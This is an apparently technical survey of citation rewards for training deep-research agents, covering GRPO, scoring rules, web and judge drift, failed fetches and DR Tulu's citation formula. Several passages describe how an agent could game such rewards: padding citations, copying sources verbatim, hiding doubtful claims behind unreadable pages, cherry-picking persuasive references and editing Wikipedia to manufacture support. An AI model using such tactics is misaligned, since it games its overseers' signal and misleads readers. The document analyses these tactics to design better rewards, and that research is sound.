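# Frozen web snapshots and document caches for reproducible citation rewards

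## How citation rewards work and where they read the source text

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads pages and writes an answer or report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, usually called "deep research", and several groups have published open versions with their training code. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A citation reward is a training score for how well the cited sources support the claims they are cited for.

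A scorer needs the claim and the text of the source to compute a citation reward. The claim stays as the agent wrote it, but a source on the open web may change or vanish. Every search during training also requires a call to an outside service. Developers have therefore tried to keep the sources fixed. Some save the text that the agent received, or store search responses for reuse. Others replace the web with a Wikipedia dump, a web crawl, or a language model that writes the search results. What each method keeps fixed depends on where source text enters the training loop.

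### One rollout and one update

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a training question, from first search to final answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop over four actions: think, tool, answer and cite. At each step the model picks an action and writes its content. If the action is a tool call, software runs the search or opens the page and adds the result to the model's context. The loop ends when the model picks the answer action. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent three tools. One returns titles, addresses and snippets for a query, one shows the first 10,000 characters of a page, and one finds a keyword in an opened page and returns the surrounding text.

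Both groups turn scores into updates with a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts of the same question with each other; Zhang and colleagues drew eight per question. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give the advantage of rollout i in a group of G as

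A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i. Take four rollouts with rewards 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation gives 0.87 in place of 1; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The update raises the probability of the words the model wrote in the first two rollouts and lowers it for the other two, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Text that came back from a tool does not count in the update, since the model did not write it.

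Advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, and if all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the question. The division also hides how large the differences were. Rewards of 0.61, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.59 again give +1, +1, −1 and −1, so when rollouts are nearly tied, a 0.02 fluctuation in scoring can drive as large an update as a real difference in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a known bias toward questions with little variation. Some researchers propose removing the division, though this gives less weight to hard questions that only a few rollouts get right.

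### Precision and recall on a small answer

Citation recall is the extent to which claims that need support get it from their citations, and citation precision is the extent to which citations are relevant to, or support, their claims. The exact rules vary. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark, gives clear early definitions of both.

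In ALCE, a sentence has recall 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, read together, entail it, and recall 0 otherwise. A citation has precision 0 if its sentence has recall 0, or if it cannot support the sentence alone but the sentence's other citations together can. Otherwise its precision is 1. The scorer averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

Suppose an agent writes three sentences about a bridge. Source A is a local history page, which records that the bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry. Source B is a council notice banning lorries from the bridge.

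| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A and B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| It replaced a ferry that carried 200 people a day. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
| Lorries may not use it. | B | 1 | B: 1 |

Recall is 2/3 and precision 2/4. The passenger figure sinks the second sentence, because source A mentions the ferry but no number.

Two papers can report different precision for the same answer solely because their scoring rules differ. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge passes a citation if the snippet supports some key points of the sentence, so source A would probably pass because it supports the point about the ferry, and precision would rise to 3/4. *DEEPRUBRIC* also checks whether an uncited sentence needs a citation before marking it down, whereas ALCE counts every sentence.

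High citation scores are also easy to get. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that passage, the citation scores were almost perfect, but the answer covered little of the question. Training rewards usually include other signals. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives citations a tenth of the total weight, and Zhang and colleagues add the citation-based part of their reward only when the final answer is correct.

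### What changes when the web changes

The reward for one rollout can be written as

r = R(q, y, s, e, J)

where q is the question, y the answer, s the search results the agent received, e the source text against which the scorer checks the citations, and J the judge, the language model that decides whether a source text supports a claim. The question does not depend on the web. The answer, once written, does not change either, but the agent wrote it after reading s, so the same model may write a different answer next month. A change in the web alters s for every new rollout. It alters e only if the scorer goes back to the web for the text.

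Researchers call such a reward non-stationary because the same answer can earn different scores on different days. If the council takes down its notice about lorries, the third sentence loses its support, and recall falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and precision from 2/4 to 1/4, even though the agent's answer is unchanged. When *EverydayBench* (2026) judged one fixed set of agent runs against live pages, the mean score fell by more than seven points in 30 days. Search results also change. When *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reran its queries after three months, the top results were largely different pages.

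GRPO cancels drift that lowers every reward in a group by the same amount, because the mean falls equally and the advantages don't change. It doesn't cancel drift that affects rollouts unequally. In the four-rollout example, if the page behind the second rollout's citations fails to load, that rollout's reward might drop from 0.8 to 0.4. The mean becomes 0.5, the standard deviation about 0.17, and the advantages +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training now discourages the second rollout, which it would have encouraged, and pushes harder toward the first, even though the first rollout's reward hasn't changed.

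A developer who wants citation scores to repeat has to freeze the judge as well as the sources, because the judge's behavior can also change. Many judges are commercial models that run on someone else's servers. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias rather than citations, a hosted Gemini judge changed its labels between scoring rounds although the researchers had changed nothing. The measured rate fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one condition and rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in another. Providers also retire models. *OneDayAgent* (2026) reports 80.39% for one set of agent runs under its original judge and 77.27% under its replacement. The closest case to citation scoring is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), where a judge checked 31,980 citations and its reported checking effort dropped for a stretch in the middle of the run. The judge agreed with a human label on 86% of early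 citations and 73% of those from that stretch, but the comparison covered only 101 citations and the difference could be chance.

### Three places to read the evidence

A scorer can get e by fetching the live page again at scoring time, by using the text captured during the rollout, or by looking up a document in a fixed corpus (a set of documents that does not change during training). This choice determines which faults the scorer can detect.

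| Fault | Live address, fetched again | Text captured during the rollout | Document in a fixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Yes, but a blocked page can look dead | No, if the page died after capture | No |
| Changed page | Only as lost or gained support, unless an older copy exists | No | No |
| Unsupported claim | Yes, against today's text | Yes, against what the agent received | Yes, against the stored document |
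| False source | No | No | No |

Fetching the cited page again is the closest to what a reader does when clicking a citation. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For GPT-5 Mini, 99.3% of links worked and 87.4% of pages were relevant, but only 38.9% of citations passed the factual check. A reward that checked only whether links worked would have penalized almost none of these citations. The 38.9% figure may be somewhat too low, because the relevance check read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the factual check had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down.

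Even the simplest of these checks is unreliable. Many publishers refuse automated visitors with the error code 403, and Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, met that code on 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model. When they tried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. *ScholarEval* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the addresses of missing papers return 200, the code for success. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) documents further failures caused by timeouts, rate limits and text that a program mistakes for an address. A reward that treats all these failures as bad citations penalises the agent for network and parsing errors.

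A link can be dead because the page was taken down or because the model invented the address. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive held a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, while four of the company's search-equipped chat models had no stale links. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links classed as hallucinated must have pointed to real pages. The distinction still matters for training, because an agent can learn not to invent addresses but can't keep a site from closing.

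Checking citations against text captured during the rollout avoids a second fetch. Zhang and colleagues extract the cited addresses from the final answer, at most 20 so that the agent cannot raise its reward by citing everything, and give the judge only the text the rollout holds for each: snippets, opened pages and keyword matches. This tests whether the agent had grounds for its claim at the time, which is arguably the fairest thing to reward. It also exposes invented sources, because the rollout holds no text for an address the agent never retrieved. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* directly scores the fraction of cited identifiers that a tool call returned. Captured text cannot show that a page disappeared a week later, and it fixes e only for rollouts that have already happened. The next rollout searches the live web and may find different pages.

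The practice of keeping extracts goes back to WebGPT, an early research agent from OpenAI that used a version of GPT-3 connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine, live both in training and in use (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The model had a command to quote from the current page, and the software stored the extract with the page's title and domain so that human raters could check the answer without doing their own research. Apart from reproducibility, a frozen corpus has the advantage that no agent can edit it. *WebGPT* notes that a model able to fill in forms on the live web could edit Wikipedia to manufacture a reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the habit if the model stumbled on it. Nakano and colleagues thought the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries and follow links.

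Two years later, ALCE switched to fixed corpora. Its stated reason was reproducibility, since earlier work had relied on commercial search engines and human raters, which made results hard to repeat or compare. Two of its three question sets use a Wikipedia snapshot from 20 December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. The third uses Sphere, a filtered web crawl of 899 million passages. ALCE is a test and supplies no training data, but the same setup works for training. If the retrieval software is also fixed, a given query always returns the same passages, so neither s nor e changes.

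The agent cannot cite documents that the corpus lacks. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the commonly used 2018 Wikipedia corpus and found that it lacked the evidence needed for 3,321 of them. Their reward scored only the final answer, and the model still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory. In 866 cases, some rollouts in the group were right and others wrong, so lucky recall influenced how the model learned to search. Adding the missing documents improved answer accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training algorithm did. Zhao and colleagues did not measure citations, but a citation reward on the same corpus might fail in a different way, by penalising true claims that no document in the corpus supports.

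### Reproducible scores and correct scores

Freezing the sources helps ensure that the same answer gets the same score each time, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of what the reward was meant to capture. Citation rewards check only whether the cited evidence supports a claim, which the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes from whether the claim is true.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) describe an error in a Wikipedia table of the dukes of Châtellerault. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy in 1515, but the table dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. An agent that repeats this date and cites the table gets full marks for support on every run that uses the snapshot, whereas on the live web an editor might correct the entry.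 From a random sample of a frozen November 2024 dump, Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. When two articles disagree, two rollouts can make opposite claims, each cite the article that agrees with it, and both receive the full citation reward.

An agent may learn to use this during training. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. The model sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and in one case it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

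A frozen judge also repeats its mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge models on the same 624 claim-source pairs, with human-reviewed labels. On factual support, the judges were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy, but they wrongly rejected anywhere from 18% to 47% of properly supported claims. They rarely passed a claim that the researchers had deliberately falsified. All the pairs came from a single report built to be difficult, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary answers. The direction of the error matters more for training, because an agent loses reward for good citations when the judge is this strict. Leung and colleagues expect the agent to respond by hedging more or citing less.

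## How fast live search results and cited pages change

Scores for unchanged answers can fall by several points within weeks. *EverydayBench* (November 2026) scored one fixed set of agent outputs three times against the live pages the agents had cited. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The likely cause is page drift, in which pages change or disappear after an agent cites them.

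### Judging the same outputs again

The benchmark's 77 tasks are everyday jobs such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75. In one, the agent recommends one to three studio flats to rent. A program recomputes the monthly costs and checks them against the user's limit. A judge model then opens the cited listings and looks for each flat's rent and availability date. It uses what it finds to score each part of the delivered work from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of those scores gives the task score. If a landlord raises the rent a week later, the cited page no longer supports a claim that was true when the agent wrote it.

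The percentages therefore measure task completion and not citations alone, so we can't tell from them how many citations lost their support. A pure citation score could fall faster, because the arithmetic and formatting that also count toward the task score don't go out of date. On the other hand, rents and prices change much faster than most pages an agent would cite in a report on history or chemistry. The loss of seven and a half points in a month is evidence that drift matters, but that figure can't be assumed to apply to citation rewards. The scores fell by about 0.30 points a day over the first 20 days and 0.16 a day over the next ten. Perhaps the most time-sensitive claims fail first, though three measurements are too few to establish a pattern.

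The judge was a hosted model, GPT-5.4, so it could have changed too. When the researchers scored one run five times, the results ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%, so ordinary randomness in the judge can't explain the decline. In a second experiment, they ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and judged each run promptly. A judge that had become stricter would have given the later runs lower scores, but the scores showed no systematic decline, so a gradual change in the judge is also unlikely.

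The three agents also kept their ranking by average score across those 30 days. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings stayed the same, and about one in eight changed. Some of these reversals may be due to run-to-run variation in the agents rather than changes in the web. They still matter for reinforcement learning, which compares attempts at a single question and so can't average out the differences over 77 tasks.

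### How much search results turn over

Search results change as well. Researchers usually compare two sets of results by their Jaccard overlap, which *Don't Measure Once* (2026) defines as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two sets of pages is the number of pages that appear in both, divided by the number of different pages in the two sets together. If two searches each return three pages and share two of them, there are four different pages and the overlap is 0.5. If they share only one, the overlap is 0.2. Both values are lower than the share of pages that survive, which is two thirds in the first example and one third in the second.

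*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searched the web for 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. It repeated the searches about three months later. The top three results had a mean overlap of 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. Accounting for rank lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.24. Typically, one or two of the three pages for a question remained, often in a different order.

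*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) repeated searches on politics, science, shopping and general topics after about two months. Ordinary Google results overlapped by 45%, which means two lists of ten links would share about six. The links in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the ordinary results, overlapped by only 18%.

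Some search systems give different results when a query is repeated immediately, so part of this turnover has little to do with the passage of time. *Don't Measure Once* tracked the sources that AI search engines cited between January and March 2026 and found average overlaps of 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next. That is lower than the overlap Kirsten and colleagues found for ordinary Google results after two months, although the queries differed. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, repeated its 10,000 queries at intervals of about five hours because a gap of days or weeks would have mixed the system's own randomness with changes in the index. The three-month and two-month comparisons do mix them, so their figures don't measure drift alone.

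In training, a group of rollouts for the same question usually runs within a short period, so an index that changes over three months barely affects comparisons within the group. Randomness from one search to the next does affect them, because one rollout may receive a good page that another misses with the same query. The problem is worse if the search tool returns an answer written by a language model. Kirsten and colleagues asked five such systems questions that allowed only yes, no or mixed as an answer, and between 9% and 27% of the answers changed within five minutes, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In one case, an AI Overview answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later the system answered that it does.

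Search results can also change when the underlying documents have not. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeatedly sent YouTube's search interface queries restricted to past dates, so new uploads could not affect the results. After three months, the overlap with the first set of results had fallen to about 0.3. Deletions could not explain this, because later searches returned videos that earlier ones had missed. Looking up videos by their identifiers did not produce the same inconsistency. YouTube's interface isn't a web search engine, but the contrast suggests that search results are less stable than the pages they link to, so a developer who saves every cited page should also save the search results.

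### When different pages give much the same answer

Search results can change quickly without the evidence getting worse. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tested this with a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. The judge first works from memory, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and abstains if it remains uncertain. The researchers had set the two uncertainty thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. They then gave the judge pages from three months later without changing the thresholds. With a limit of 20%, the error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA. The share of answers the judge ruled on also changed little, rising by four to six percentage points at the stricter limits on TriviaQA and moving by at most two elsewhere.

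Kirsten and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, using a language model to list the concepts each system's output covered. The coverage remained largely stable over the two months even though the links changed. For many questions, several pages contain the same facts, so one can replace another.

This is reassuring for rewards that score only the final answer, but it is weaker evidence about citation rewards. A trivia answer stays correct whichever page confirms it, while a citation is checked against the one page it names. The error rate could also stay the same while many individual verdicts flip in opposite directions, and those flips matter for a reward that compares individual rollouts.

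### Dead, invented and unreadable addresses

A citation can also fail because its address doesn't open. Rao and colleagues tested 53,090 addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% returned an error or no connection, excluding pages that refused automated visitors. Failed addresses with no record in the Wayback Machine, which the models had probably invented, made up 3% to 13% of all citations. The other failed addresses were in the archive but had gone stale.

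| System | Did not resolve | No archive record | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Only the stale column reflects change in the web, and it doesn't show how fast that change happens. The reports came from an existing collection, so a page could have gone offline after the agent cited it or long before. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds, which seems too confident given the gaps in the archive.

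An agent may cite a page that no longer exists without inventing anything. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published made-up material online, waited for Chinese AI search services to cite it, and deleted it after day 11. One service, Doubao, still cited some of the deleted material on days 12 to 15, probably from a cache or an outdated index. In training, a scorer that tried to fetch such a page would record a failure even though the search tool had given the agent the page's text.

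Over longer periods, pages change more often than they disappear. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reviews earlier studies of links in scholarly writing. In one study of theses and dissertations, 23% of the references had dead links and about half pointed to pages whose content had changed. Another study, from 2016, found changes in more than 75% of the web pages that scholarly articles cited. These figures don't measure how often a page stopped supporting the claim it was cited for, since many of the changes must be harmless to the claim.

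Web pages disappear gradually, over years. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. At a similar rate, few pages would vanish during a training run of days or weeks. If a live scorer often fails to open cited pages during training, the cause is more likely to be an invented address or a problem with how the scorer reads the web.

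Invented and stale web addresses are fairly easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But for another 10% to 20% of the addresses in the corrected answers, the tool couldn't determine whether the page existed.

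A real browser helps only partly with these unclear cases. In an earlier set of answers, about a fifth of the addresses returned neither a working page nor a plain "not found". The researchers opened 600 of them in an automated browser. Of these, 32% loaded, 57% were blocked by a paywall, robot check or similar barrier, and 11% were dead. Almost all the pages that had limited the rate of requests loaded. Those that had refused automated visitors with the code 403 were nearly all live, as the previous section noted, but the browser could read only 16% of them. A citation scorer needs a page's text, so confirming that the page exists isn't enough. By these proportions, about 14% of all the addresses in that set would have been unreadable or dead even for a scorer with a browser.

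The link failure rate depends heavily on the system and the fetching software. Onweller and colleagues used a page reader that can run scripts, and retried failed requests up to five times. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19.2% of the links from the open model Llama 4 Maverick. Rate limits affected fewer than 0.3% of their evaluations. Their link check still gives a zero whether a page is missing, blocked or times out. *EverydayBench* instead records an inaccessible page as "unverified" and leaves the judge to decide how much it matters.

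Even a person reading error logs can misjudge why a page failed to load. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* gives no citation scores for three of its 13 tested configurations, and an appendix sorts the reasons for such gaps into four groups. Its examples of non-existent or fabricated addresses include moe.gov.cn and gd.gov.cn, but these are the real websites of China's education ministry and the Guangdong provincial government, so the fetch probably failed for some other reason.

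### What failed fetches do to the training signal

A drop in scores doesn't change GRPO's advantages if it reduces every rollout's reward by the same proportion, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. For example, if failed fetches cut the previous section's rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 by 10% each, the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.18, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

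Random failures do more damage. Suppose every report has ten citations and its reward is the share that the scorer finds supported. Let N be the number actually supported, which varies between rollouts of the same question with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Each supported citation fails to load with probability 0.1, and the scorer then counts it as unsupported. Assume failures are independent of one another and of the report's quality.

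Let K be the number of citations that the scorer counts as supported. For a given N, K follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.9N and variance 0.9 × 0.1 × N = 0.09N. The total variance of K is the variance of its mean plus the mean of its variance:

Var(K) = Var(0.9N) + E(0.09N) = 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 8 = 0.81 + 0.72

The reward is K/10, so both variance terms are divided by 100. Differences in quality contribute 0.0081 to the variance of the reward, and random fetch failures contribute 0.0072. Quality therefore accounts for 0.0081/0.0153, or about 53%, of the variation that GRPO turns into advantages, and fetch failures account for the rest.

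The same calculation for other failure rates shows how quickly the signal weakens:

| Chance that a supported citation fails to load | Variance from quality | Variance from failed fetches | Share from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0098 | 0.0008 | 93% |
| 5% | 0.0090 | 0.0038 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.0072 | 53% |
| 20% | 0.0064 | 0.0128 | 33% |

If one report has nine supported citations and another has eight, the better report scores higher about 64% of the time at a failure rate of 10%. The two tie about 24% of the time, and the worse report scores higher the remaining 12%. The problem grows as the rollouts become more alike, which may happen as training succeeds. If the standard deviation of N, the number of supported citations, falls from 1 to 0.5, quality accounts for only 22% of the variance in scores.

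Real failures are not independent, and the direction of the error depends on how they cluster. If every rollout in a group cites the same blocked page, all lose the same amount and the advantages don't change. But if a report takes all its citations from one site and that site goes down, all of its citations fail together. In the extreme case, where each report has a 10% chance of losing all its citations, quality explains only about 12% of the variance.

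Independent failures mainly slow training, because they favour no particular behaviour and their effects average out over enough questions. Blocking by publishers doesn't average out. Rao and colleagues found the 403 refusals concentrated among academic sites such as ScienceDirect, MDPI and Oxford University Press. Depending on the model, these refusals made up 21% to 25% of cited addresses in architecture and 3% to 9% in law. An agent that gets a zero whenever the scorer can't open a journal article would have a reason to cite an open web page instead, even if the article were the better source.

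A scorer can avoid much of this by leaving unreadable citations out of the calculation. In the ten-citation example, suppose unsupported citations also fail to load 10% of the time and the reward is the supported share of the citations that do load. Quality then contributes 0.0100 to the variance and failed fetches about 0.0021, so quality's share of the variance rises from 53% to about 83%. However, an agent could learn to attach doubtful claims to pages the scorer can't read, because bad citations to those pages wouldn't lower the reward.

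## DR Tulu: a citation reward trained on live search

Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions trained DR Tulu-8B, a research agent with eight billion parameters, on live search. The scorer checked the agent's citations against captured text, so a page that changed or disappeared after a rollout could not alter that rollout's score.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example rollouts, mostly generated by GPT-5, to teach it to search and cite. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. The agent had three tools: a Google search through a reseller called Serper, a page reader, and a search of open-access papers that returns relevant paragraphs.

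Most of the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. The rest comes from three smaller rewards for citations, well-formed output, and the number of searches, up to three searches.

### From an answer to a score

The agent attaches an identifier to each claim it wants to support, and each identifier stands for one snippet or page. A citation store maps the identifiers to the captured text. Scoring then takes five steps:

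1. The scorer extracts the claims from the answer, along with the identifiers cited for each.
2. For a claim with citations, it joins the cited texts together, and the judge rates their support for the claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim gets 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
3. The judge rates the joined text as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0). A claim without citations gets 1.
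4. The scorer combines support r and relevance p into an F1 score for the claim, f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0. It averages f over all claims.
5. It calculates the share of distinct identifiers in the answer that exist in the store. An answer with no citations gets 0 for this part.

The final formula is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of identifiers that exist

Shao and colleagues call r recall and p precision. The first section's three sentences about a bridge show how the formula works. Source A records that the bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry, and source B is the council's ban on lorries.

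| Claim | Cites | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It replaced a ferry that carried 200 people a day. | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lorries may not use it. | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.89 and both identifiers exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.93. Under ALCE's stricter rules, the same answer had a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/4. DR Tulu's formula gives partial credit for the ferry. The needless citation of B in the first sentence also doesn't lower the reward, because the judge reads A and B together.

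Small changes to the answer show which answers the formula rewards. The calculations assume that all three claims need a citation and that the judge finds no support when there is no text to read.

| Version of the answer | Average F1 | Identifiers that exist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 2 of 2 | 0.93 |
| Third claim has no citation | 0.56 | 2 of 2 | 0.73 |
| Third claim cites an invented identifier | 0.56 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 |
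| Real identifiers, but none supports its claim | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0.40 |
| No citations | 0 | none | 0 |

The reward sensibly penalises inventing a source more than leaving one out. But an answer whose citations are all real but useless still gets 0.40. An example answer in the paper may contain a citation of this kind. It claims that catalogues of gene variants emphasise the need for functional studies, and it cites a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". That sounds like a plain list of variants, but the paper prints only the title, so the snippet may have contained more.

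The 0.40 part of the reward matters less as training goes on. Copying identifiers correctly is easy to learn, and once every rollout does it, GRPO cancels this part out. The useful signal then comes from the F1 part.

The relevance rating adds very little to that signal. Text that supports a claim, even partially, is almost always relevant to it, so when relevance is 0, support is nearly always 0 too, and F1 would be zero anyway. In practice, a claim scores 0, 2/3 or 1 depending on its support. The reward has no real penalty for padding a claim with extra sources, even though one of its two ratings is called precision.

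An agent could also score well by copying its sources word for word. Shao and colleagues rely on the rubrics to prevent this. During training, a language model compares the rollouts for a question and writes new criteria that separate good rollouts from bad ones. Some of these criteria penalise faults, including verbatim copying and excessive citation, according to Shao and colleagues' announcement of the model.

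### What captured text keeps fixed

A developer who saves the citation store can check a claim against the same text a year later. Shao and colleagues also used a dated version of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025, which should reduce the risk that the provider changes the judge during training.

The judge's scoring is still somewhat random. When Shao and colleagues had the larger GPT-4.1 score the same rollouts twice, the average rubric score went from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Scores for individual rollouts could have changed more than these averages did.

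The next rollout searches again and may receive different text. Shao and colleagues sent 100 of the agent's queries to Google twice and counted how many of the top ten results matched.

| Time between the two searches | Same result anywhere in the top ten | Same result at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 7.67 | 5.64 |
| About one week | 6.01 | 2.93 |

About four of the ten results were different after a week, but more than two were different when the researchers repeated the query immediately. More than half of the week's turnover may therefore be due to randomness in the search results rather than changes in the web. DR Tulu's software caches repeated tool calls, which removes this randomness when two rollouts send exactly the same query, but the model writes new queries in each rollout and often phrases them differently.

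This randomness should affect a citation reward based on captured text less than it affects a reward for a complete or correct answer. An agent with poor search results can still earn the full citation reward if it claims only what those results support. Its rubric score would probably be lower, because the answer would be incomplete.

The total reward also changes during training, by design, because the rubrics change. Each question has permanent criteria. For most questions, a language model wrote these from search results that the developers fetched before training. The software also keeps up to five newer criteria per question, chosen because they best separate the current rollouts. The same answer could therefore earn a different total reward later in training, even with an identical citation score.

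### What 70 days of live search cost

The final training run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. It completed 4,000 steps, or 14.5 passes through the questions, at an average of about 25 minutes per step. Each step used 32 questions with eight rollouts each, so the run produced about a million rollouts. Shao and colleagues report an average of three to four tool calls per rollout, which means the agent made three to four million calls, some of them served from the cache.

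The search services limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Shao and colleagues reduced the waiting by sending each request as soon as a rollout made it and working on other rollouts in the meantime. The limits still determined how fast training ran, so more processors would not have sped it up. DEEPRUBRIC trained on fixed corpora instead of live search.

Search fees were probably a minor cost. Shao and colleagues priced ten searches at about $0.0075. At that rate, four million searches would cost around $3,000, and the true figure should be lower because many calls went to other tools or to the cache. They used Crawl4AI, a free program, to read web pages during training. Saving time is therefore the strongest practical argument for a local corpus in this case.

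Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. A local corpus would not have removed the delay from these calls. The reward formula requires two ratings for each cited claim, one for support and one for relevance, and DR Tulu's answers to science questions contain about 36 citations on average. If each training answer had 30 cited claims and each rating took a separate call, a step with 256 rollouts would need more than 15,000 calls to the judge, compared with roughly 1,000 tool calls.

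*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, which reuses DR Tulu's citation formula, has a setting that turns off the F1 part and leaves only the check that identifiers exist. That check needs no judge, so it takes almost no compute. However, it gives a full score to the answer in the table above whose citations are real but useless.

DR Tulu's developers switched the citation reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped, though they don't report by how much. During the 2,700 steps without it, the reward for well-formed output still gave some credit for including at least one citation, but it didn't check whether the source supported the claim. The full citation reward was active for about 1,300 of the 4,000 steps.

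### Citation quality before and after training

The main evidence on DR Tulu's citations comes from AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, or SQAv2, a test of cited answers to 100 scientific questions. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes how the test scores citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of each claim's citations that support it at least partially, averaged over claims. A citation gets half credit if only the source's title is available and the judge considers the source likely to be relevant. The judge's instructions in *AstaBench* (2025) allow consecutive sentences to share citations and exclude general introductory sentences.

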